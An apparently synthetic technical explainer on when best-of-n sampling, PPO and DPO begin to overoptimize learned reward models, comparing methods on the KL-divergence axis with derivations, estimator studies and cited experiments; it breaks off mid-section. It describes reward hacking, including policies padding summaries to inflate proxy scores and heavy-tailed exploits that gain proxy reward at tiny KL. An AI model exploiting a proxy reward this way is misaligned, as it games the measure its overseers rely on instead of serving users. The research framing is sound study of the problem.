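# When Best-of-n, PPO and Direct Preference Optimization Start to Overoptimize at the Same KL Divergence

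## What are the three methods, and what does it mean to overoptimize?

Preference tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers that people wrote. It trains the model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

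Developers use these judgments in several ways. Best-of-n sampling draws a number of answers and keeps the one that a learned scoring model rates highest. Reinforcement learning, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changes the model itself so that its answers score higher. Direct alignment algorithms, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, train on the judgments without a separate scoring model. With any of these methods, optimizing past some point can make the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Comparing where this starts under each method requires a common scale. The usual candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the model it started as.

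### Preference pairs and the reward model

In this literature, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the response that won the comparison ($y_w$) and the one that lost ($y_l$). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built such a dataset, which many later studies reuse. The prompts were Reddit posts, and the responses were short summaries from several models and from the original posters. Hired labelers picked the better summary in each pair.

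A choice between two summaries is not yet a score. Most work gets from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of a win:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The better response wins about 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and about 88% when it is 2. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and DPO later relies on this property.

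The reward model $r_\phi$ is an estimate of this hidden reward. In the usual construction it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is logistic regression on reward gaps, so the loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. The output of $r_\phi$ is the proxy reward, which substitutes for the labelers' judgments. The model has learned their preferences only from the responses in the dataset.

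### Best-of-n and PPO

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) classes it as an inference-time method because it doesn't change the language model's weights. It still defines a new policy, since the returned responses follow a distribution that favors responses that the reward model scores highly. A short formula in $n$ gives this policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Only the choice of $n$ limits how strongly the method optimizes against the reward model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that best-of-n trusts the reward model too much, with no regularization.

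PPO changes the weights. The standard objective rewards a high proxy score and charges for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

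The KL divergence thus measures how much likelier each whole response has become, averaged over the tuned model's own responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At 6 nats, a typical response from the tuned model is about 400 times as likely as it was under the reference policy (taking the geometric mean).

Because the penalty is itself an average over sampled responses, one can fold it into the reward for each response, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did:

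$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second function is directly relevant to overoptimization, because a reward model's scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

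Training then runs in a loop. The current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a separate value network estimates what score to expect. The difference between outcome and expectation, the advantage $\hat A_t$, tells the algorithm which tokens to make likelier. With $u_t$ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability before the update, PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(u_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

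*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clip, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band in one update. Unlike the KL penalty, the clip limits only the change from the policy before the update, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference policy. PPO also works without the KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), and some of the main experiments on overoptimization use it that way.

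### From the optimum to the direct losses

For any fixed reward $r$, the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by the exponential of the scaled reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. This operation is exponential tilting. The proof, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out in full, comes down to rearranging the objective after dividing it by $\beta$:

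$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Knowing the answer does not help much by itself, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) got around this by solving for the reward instead of the policy:

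$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and the awkward term disappears, since it is the same for both responses and only the gap counts. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of two policies, one known and one trainable. The quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

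is the implicit reward. A policy in training has one whether or not anybody computes it, and direct alignment algorithms fit it to the preference pairs in place of a reward model. Write $\Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the implicit reward gap between winner and loser. In the common notation of Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, every method in the family minimizes the average of some convex function $g(\Delta)$ over the dataset, and the methods differ in the choice of $g$.

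| Method | Loss $g(\Delta)$ | What the gradient does once $\Delta$ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ (logistic) | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| IPO | $(\Delta-1)^2$ (squared) | Pulls the gap back toward 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\Delta)$ (hinge) | Nothing |

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly get the most weight in the gradient, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin get very little, though never zero.

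IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) was designed to address that "never zero". Suppose one response beats another in every recorded comparison, as always happens when a single labeler judges a pair once. Bradley-Terry can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite reward gap, and exponential tilting then gives the loser probability zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replaced the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows, with a loss that has a fixed target. Their loss is the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios, $\Delta/\beta$, and the constant $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the regularization strength. Setting $\beta = 2\tau$ gives the form in the table, up to a constant factor.

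The name SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) refers to two different losses. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the first to human preferences. It uses a hinge loss to compare the raw log-probabilities of the winner and loser, without a reference policy, and a second term keeps the model near its starting point by rewarding imitation of a target answer. Liu and colleagues divided each probability by the reference policy's probability and dropped the second term. They compare the resulting loss to a support vector machine and DPO to logistic regression. Comparisons with DPO and IPO usually use this later version, as does the table.

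The direct methods normally learn offline, from a fixed set of responses that other models may have written. PPO learns online, from responses that the current policy has just produced.

### Gold reward, and who plays the human

Optimization is meant to raise the proxy reward, so a rising proxy reward cannot reveal overoptimization. Detecting it requires a second measure that the optimizer doesn't use, called the gold reward. Using human raters for this would take a very large number of judgments, because a curve of quality against KL needs many points, and neighboring points differ so little that each needs many judgments to measure precisely.

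In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labeling by using a model instead. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried something similar on a small scale, with a sentiment classifier as a mock labeler. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They generated pairs of responses to the same prompts with a policy and labeled the response with the higher gold score as the winner, which yielded 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then used best-of-n and PPO to optimize against a proxy alone, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. Each further point on the curve takes some computing time but no human labor.

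In this design, the gold model is right by definition. Real labelers sometimes choose an answer that only looks correct, and a policy can learn to produce such answers. The design cannot detect that failure because the gold labels come from a model, so there are no human wishes for them to misrepresent. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also acknowledge that reward models may be too similar to one another for the synthetic results to carry over to real settings. The gold and proxy models in their experiments share an architecture, and wherever both miss the same flaw, the gold curve will look better than human ratings would.

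Direct methods don't train a separate proxy, but studies of them still need a gold measure. Tang, Guo and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose between the tuned model's summary and the one in the dataset. A win rate from one judge and a reward score from another are in different units, which limits how closely one can compare the resulting curves.

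### When exploitation begins

Suppose a reward model is trained on summaries of 20 to 50 words. Longer summaries in that range are usually better because they cover more of the post, so the model learns to score longer summaries higher. (Gao and colleagues use answer length in a similar hypothetical example.) A little optimization produces fuller summaries, and both the proxy score and the gold score rise. With more optimization, the summaries reach 80 words and have nothing left to cover, so the gold score levels off while the proxy score keeps rising. At 150 words, the summaries are mostly padding, and the gold score is falling even though the proxy score is still rising.

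Overoptimization is the regime in which further optimization of the proxy, or of the preference loss, lowers gold quality. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of an online course on the subject, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does well on the proxy even for prompts it has never seen, but the proxy measures the wrong thing. In the summary example, testing the reward model on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem, because the rule about length is sound between 20 and 50 words.

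The definition mentions the preference loss to cover the direct methods, which have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues concede that "reward hacking" is not well defined without one. But the direct methods' win rates still rise and then fall, which is enough for the definition to apply.

"Exploit onset" can mean either the KL divergence at which gold quality peaks (peak KL for short) or the KL divergence at which a specific bad behavior, such as padding or repetition, becomes clearly more frequent than in the reference policy. Both matter for comparing methods, and they can differ. Padding may spread well before the gold peak if the summaries are improving in other ways at the same time, and a judge that scores long answers higher may never penalize padding.

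### Why compare at equal KL

Best-of-n is controlled by the number of samples, PPO by the number of update steps, and DPO by the number of passes through a dataset, and these quantities can't be converted into one another. Compute is little better for comparing the methods. Best-of-n generates $n$ responses for every question, whereas PPO and DPO use most of their compute once, during training, and DPO saves compute by not generating text as it trains.

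The parameter $\beta$ looks more promising because it appears in both the PPO objective and the direct losses, but best-of-n has no $\beta$, and its meaning differs between direct losses. Tang and colleagues expand each loss around the starting policy and find that the strength of the pull toward the reference is $\beta$ times $|g''(0)/g'(0)|$. That ratio is 1 for IPO's squared loss and one half for DPO's logistic loss, so near the start DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$ for the same restraint. The hinge loss is a straight line there, so the expansion misses its restraint, which begins at the margin. The direct losses also restrain the policy only on responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence averages over responses the policy generates. Even under PPO alone, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences,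 so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hit a target KL.

The KL divergence depends only on the two distributions, not on the procedure that produced the second one. It is also somewhat related to the cause of overoptimization, because a reward model trained on responses near the reference policy has less relevant training data as the policy moves away. Gao, Schulman and Hilton nonetheless advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can move far from the reference in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and a well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal while adding almost no KL.

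## How is each method placed on the KL axis, and does equal KL mean equal optimization?

Weighing that advice requires knowing where the KL values in published plots come from. For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate them from a formula in $n$, without examining any responses. For PPO and the direct methods, they sample responses from the tuned policy and average. Both procedures aim at the KL divergence over whole responses, which is a sum over tokens:

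$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_T\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\ell_t$ is the log of the ratio between token $t$'s probability under the tuned policy and its probability under the reference policy, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This quantity is called the reverse KL because it averages over the tuned policy's responses, and it is what "KL divergence" normally means in work on overoptimization. The forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead, and it can be many times larger for the same two policies.

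### A formula for best-of-n

The standard formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It follows from looking at ranks instead of rewards. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses to a prompt that score below a given response, so that the worst response has rank 0 and the best has rank 1. If no two responses tie, the rank of a random response is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of this, $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response at rank $u$. With $n=4$, the top response becomes four times as likely and a median response half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

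$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the middle integral equals $-1/n$. The reward model, the task and the length of the responses have all dropped out.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Highest possible win rate over the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% |
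| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

The table includes $d$ because Gao and colleagues wrote their fitted curves in terms of it. The win rates apply when the same reward model selects the best-of-n sample and judges the comparison. They equal $n/(n+1)$ because the best of $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be any of them, and $n$ of those draws belong to best-of-n.

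Doubling $n$ adds less than 0.7 nats of KL, so best-of-n needs a very large $n$ to reach high KL. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 draws per prompt to reach 10 nats, and reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion draws. Best-of-n curves therefore cover only the low end of the range that PPO and DPO can cover in one training run.

Many papers treated the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. At $n=1{,}000$ the formula gives 5.91 nats.

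The formula fails when the same response turns up more than once among the draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical. This is tiny for long responses. If no summary has a probability above $2^{-50}$, equivalent to 50 tokens at one half each, the error at 60,000 draws is below 0.00001 nats. But the error can be large for short factual answers, as it was by about 20 draws when Google's Gemma 9B model was given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" For such cases, Beirami and colleagues offer a replacement estimator that uses the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n returned.

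Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound differently. One can write any reward distribution as an increasing function of an exponential random variable. For exponential variables, the KL divergence between the largest of $n$ draws and a single draw is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Applying the same function to both can reduce the divergence but not increase it, and a one-to-one function leaves it unchanged. The proof also covers reward models that give several responses the same score, if responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities.

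The formula can therefore only overstate the KL, so a best-of-n curve that peaks at 5 nats by the formula actually peaks at 5 nats or below. On the summarization and dialogue tasks common in this literature, the correction is probably too small to matter.

Because $n$ is a whole number, best-of-n can only reach certain KL values, starting with 0.19, 0.43 and 0.64 nats for $n$ = 2, 3 and 4. This makes it hard to match another method's KL exactly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant with finer control, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with weights proportional to the exponential of the reward divided by a temperature. Lowering the temperature from very high to very low moves the result from the reference policy to ordinary best-of-n, so an experimenter can reach KL values in between.

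### Estimates for PPO and the direct methods

There is no simple formula for the KL divergence between a policy trained with PPO or DPO and its reference policy, so researchers estimate it from samples. They draw responses from the trained policy, compute each response's log-probability under both policies, and average the differences (trained minus reference). This Monte Carlo estimate is correct on average, but the differences vary widely between responses and are negative for any response that was likelier under the reference policy. A small sample can therefore give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence itself can't be negative.

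In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) used DPO to tune GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive movie reviews. They then compared KL estimators on 512 prompts. The Monte Carlo estimate was 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 with one response per prompt and 0.05 with ten.

A popular alternative, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, did much worse. It adds $r-1$ to each log-ratio, where $r$ is the reference probability divided by the new probability. The addition averages to zero and keeps every term at or above zero. In the movie-review experiment it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model had almost stopped writing negative reviews, which the reference model wrote often, so $r$ was very large whenever one appeared. The best results came from computing the KL divergence exactly at each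 token, over the whole vocabulary, and sampling only the preceding text. This cut the standard deviation to 0.11 with one response per prompt and took little extra computation.

If two methods peak several nats apart, sampling noise of 0.05 nats is negligible and a half-nat shift from the choice of estimator is tolerable. But that shift could reverse the order of two peaks that are close together.

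The same estimators also serve as penalties during training, where an estimator that measures the KL divergence correctly can still give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared the plain log-ratio with Schulman's version, each placed either in the reward or in the loss. Only the plain log-ratio in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues used it, produces the right gradient on average. In the loss, the plain log-ratio has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without penalizing divergence. Schulman's version in the loss is standard in GRPO, a PPO-like method without a value network. Its gradient, averaged over the possible next tokens, is that of the forward KL at that token, although the stated objective contains the reverse KL.

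Shah and colleagues then trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems. Runs with the plain log-ratio in the loss became unstable at several penalty strengths, and runs with Schulman's version in the reward collapsed. An answer checker supplied the rewards, so there was no learned reward model to overoptimize. But the results show that two codebases with the same $\beta$ may apply quite different penalties, which is one more reason to compare runs by measured KL.

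### Checkpoints, converged runs and sweeps over β

A single training run passes through a range of KL values, so the way to draw a curve with the least compute is to save checkpoints during the run and score each one. Another way, which takes more compute, is to train a separate policy at each of several penalty strengths and plot only where each run ends.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained each policy roughly to convergence, which takes more compute. They object to the checkpoint curves in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* because a checkpoint may be under-optimized for its KL, meaning that longer training might find a policy with the same KL divergence and a higher reward. Suppose an unpenalized PPO run passes 5 nats on its way to 30. Its objective doesn't favor getting the most reward at 5 nats. If a KL penalty holds a run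 near 5 nats, the objective does favor this, and further training can replace changes that don't raise the reward with changes that do.

If they are right, checkpoint curves could put the peak too far to the right, because the policy reaches a given proxy reward only at a higher KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, runs with a KL penalty did reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but their gold reward was no higher. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence, and the penalty worked like early stopping. In that set-up, then, the checkpoints were under-optimized for the proxy without any loss of true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, so it may not hold in other set-ups.

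Some plots mix the two designs. Every point plotted in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is a checkpoint, but the online points come from one fixed set of hyperparameters and the offline points come from a sweep over many. The offline points therefore form a cloud of good and bad configurations, and its upper edge makes a fairer comparison with the online method than its middle.

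For the direct methods, runs land at different points on the KL axis mainly because they use different values of $\beta$. IPO trains the implicit reward gap toward a target of 1, so the log-ratios of winner and loser should differ by $1/\beta$, which is 10 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 100 at $\beta=0.01$. DPO has no finite target, but its gradient fades on the same scale. With a smaller $\beta$, the probabilities therefore have to change more before the gradient becomes small. But this applies only to pairs in the dataset, so an experimenter can't set the KL divergence through $\beta$ and has to measure it afterwards.

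In their study of overoptimization in direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues trained policies with seven values of $\beta$ for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, at three model sizes. The final KL depended clearly on $\beta$, and IPO tended to end at a lower KL than the other two for the same value. One set of plots shows only the policies at the end of one pass through the data, and a second set adds four intermediate checkpoints per run. In the second set, a point at a given KL may come from the end of a run with a large $\beta$ or from early in a run with a small one. The objection about under-optimized checkpoints applies here too, so the plots of final policies are cleaner evidence.

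### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL is sensitive to responses that a policy has started to generate, while forward KL is sensitive to responses it has stopped generating. If a policy drops the worse half of the reference policy's responses and doubles the probability of the rest, its reverse KL is 0.69 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because the reference policy often generates responses that the new policy never does.

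Best-of-n is a milder case of the same thing. Mroueh gives a bound of $n-1-\log n$ for its forward KL, which is exact under the same conditions as the usual formula. At $n=64$ that is about 59 nats, compared with 3.17 for the reverse KL. Best-of-64 makes a response of median quality more than $10^{17}$ times less likely than it is under the reference policy, and the half of the reference policy's responses that fall below the median become even less likely.

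The distinction matters for the direct methods because their training data make the forward KL easy to approximate. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses first, so these responses can stand in for samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues averaged the log-ratio over held-out winning responses and reversed its sign. Win rates rose and then fell as the square root of this quantity increased, much as they did with the reverse KL. The direct methods' decline therefore appears with either direction of KL, but its location depends on which one is used, so a peak measured in forward KL can't be placed on the reverse KL axis that the best-of-n formula uses.

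### Equal KL, unequal optimization

Tang and colleagues describe KL divergence from the starting policy as a budget that both online and offline methods use up, whatever their losses or hyperparameters. But two methods can reach the same divergence in very different ways, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence.

For example, suppose the reference policy has four equally likely answers, two right and two wrong, and one of each pair opens with "Sure" and the other with "Certainly". The reward model gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One policy learns always to open with "Sure", and another learns always to be right. Each doubles the probability of two answers and drops the other two, so both have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference policy. The average proxy reward stays at 0.5 for the policy that always opens with "Sure" but rises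 to 1 for the policy that is always right. Real responses contain many neutral choices, such as punctuation and word order, and drift in each of them adds to the KL divergence.

Small targeted changes produce the opposite mismatch. If tuning raises a model's refusal rate from 1% to 10%, any user would notice, but the change adds only 0.14 nats of KL as long as the refusals and the other answers keep their wording.

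Equal KL can mean unequal optimization even without neutral drift. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure that keeps drawing responses until one scores above a threshold. Both procedures select only on the score and involve no training. If a share $w$ of responses passes the threshold, the threshold procedure has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and wins against the reference policy with probability $1-w/2$. When the threshold is set so that the KL divergence is 0.64 nats, the same as for best-of-4, the threshold procedure wins 74% of the time and best-of-4 wins 80%, as judged by the same reward model.

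KL values alone can't explain why the gold reward peaks at a higher KL for one method than for another. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it. PPO might be able to optimize further before it exploits the reward model. Or it might make more changes that don't affect the score, in which case its later peak doesn't mean it is safer.

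The objection is much weaker within a single method. Gao and colleagues report clean trends there, and policies of two different sizes reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL.

### The effect of response length

KL divergence is summed over tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer responses. A policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per token has a KL divergence of 1 nat on a 20-token summary and 10 nats on a 200-token answer. The best-of-n formula doesn't depend on length, so best-of-64 is at 3.17 nats on both tasks. The same drift per token could therefore put PPO well below best-of-64 on the KL axis for short summaries and well above it for long answers. Peak KLs from different tasks can be compared only if the responses are of similar length.

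Training can also change the length of responses. If it doubles their length and the drift per token stays the same, the KL divergence doubles too. Rafailov and colleagues regressed each response's summed log-ratio on its length in DPO models. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, than in the larger ones, and more in runs with a small KL divergence than in runs with a large one. For a weak model at low KL, a good part of the measured divergence may reflect the length of its answers.

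Dividing KL by the number of tokens removes this effect but can hide a real change in behavior. The policy that learned always to be right changed by 0.69 nats. Over a 200-token answer, that is about 0.003 nats per token, so the policy would look almost unchanged.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Whether a small KL divergence limits how far a policy can exploit its reward model depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and true quality is light-tailed, such policies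 may be no better than the reference policy.

The proof shifts a little probability to responses with extremely high scores. Suppose the share of the reference policy's responses scoring above $t$ falls like $1/t^2$, so that one in a hundred million scores at least 10,000. If a tuned policy writes such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10. When an event has a small probability $q$ under the reference policy and a much larger but still small probability $\alpha$ under the tuned one, the KL divergence is roughly $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$, which here is about 0.01 nats.

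With a light tail, the same manoeuvre requires a much larger KL divergence. If the share above $t$ fell like $e^{-t}$, scores of 10,000 would be so rare that producing them once in a thousand responses would require a KL divergence of 10 nats. In general, when the tail is light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward. Mroueh derives an explicit limit on this gain, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, for rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

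Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores were heavy-tailed on random token sequences, but they were close to normally distributed on text written by a chat model. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The best sequence scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that used it in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference policy and would gain about 0.02 in reward.

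This is decent evidence that low-KL exploits of the heavy-tailed kind didn't produce the published curves, though it comes from only two reward models. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training would more often increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

### Other possible axes

The chi-squared divergence replaces the average log-ratio with the average ratio:

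$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

Chi-squared divergence omits the logarithm used in KL, so a few responses whose probability has risen enormously can dominate it. The policy with the heavy-tailed exploit has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. If $e$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, then its mean absolute error on the tuned policy's responses is at most $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses chi-squared divergence to measure coverage, meaning how well the reference policy's responses represent those of an optimized policy. It also describes a proposal by Huang and colleagues to counter overoptimization in best-of-n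 with a chi-squared penalty.

For best-of-n, Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which gives 31 at $n=64$ and 499 at $n=1{,}000$. For trained policies, the divergence is hard to estimate. The exploit appears in one response in a thousand, so a sample of 500 would miss it about 60% of the time and give an estimate close to zero.

Win rate against the reference policy, with the proxy as judge, depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme values don't distort it. It also requires no probabilities. But it saturates near 100%, so it barely separates strong from very strong optimization. Between $n=64$ and $n=1{,}000$, the maximum win rate for best-of-n rises only from 98.5% to 99.9%, while the KL divergence nearly doubles.

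Gao and colleagues suggest using the proxy reward itself as the axis, since best-of-n and PPO both optimize it, and the two methods look more alike on that axis than on the KL axis. This comparison requires both methods to use the same reward model, and DPO uses none. DPO's implicit reward can't fill the gap, because its average over the policy's own responses is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence. For a given $\beta$, it is therefore the same axis as KL in different units. A separate reward model trained on the same preference pairs could score DPO's responses, but DPO never optimized that score.

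## What does theory predict at equal KL?

For any fixed proxy reward, exponentially tilted policies get the highest average score possible at each KL divergence. Penalized PPO trains toward such a policy, and so does DPO if its statistical assumptions hold. Best-of-n does not explicitly optimize for one, but it produces a policy close to one. If all three methods optimized the same proxy perfectly, they would gain nearly the same proxy reward at equal KL. The change in gold reward would depend on where the proxy is wrong.

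### The highest reward at a given KL

The rearranged objective that produced the tilted policy $\pi^*$ holds for every policy $\pi$, so one can write it down for both and subtract. If $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, those two terms cancel and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The right side is never negative, so no policy at that KL divergence can have a higher average reward than $\pi^*$. Lowering $\beta$ from very large values toward zero moves $\pi^*$ along the whole curve of best trade-offs, called the Pareto frontier. Any other policy at the same KL as $\pi^*$ has a lower average reward, by exactly $\beta$ times its distance from $\pi^*$. For example, a policy can fall short by using some of its KL on changes that don't affect reward, such as always opening with "Sure".

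Penalized PPO has $\pi^*$ as its ideal solution by construction. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, note that DPO shares this solution if the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences correctly. DPO also needs enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response, and with a finite dataset it can end up far from $\pi^*$.

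Two perfect optimizers of the same proxy would have the same curve of reward against KL divergence. When real methods gain different amounts of proxy reward at equal KL, at least one of them has optimized imperfectly, learned from too little data, or optimized a different effective reward. For example, DPO's implicit reward may differ from a reward model trained on the same pairs.

### How close best-of-n comes

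Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at proxy rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, while tilting multiplies it by an exponential function of the reward. How much this difference matters depends on how success is measured.

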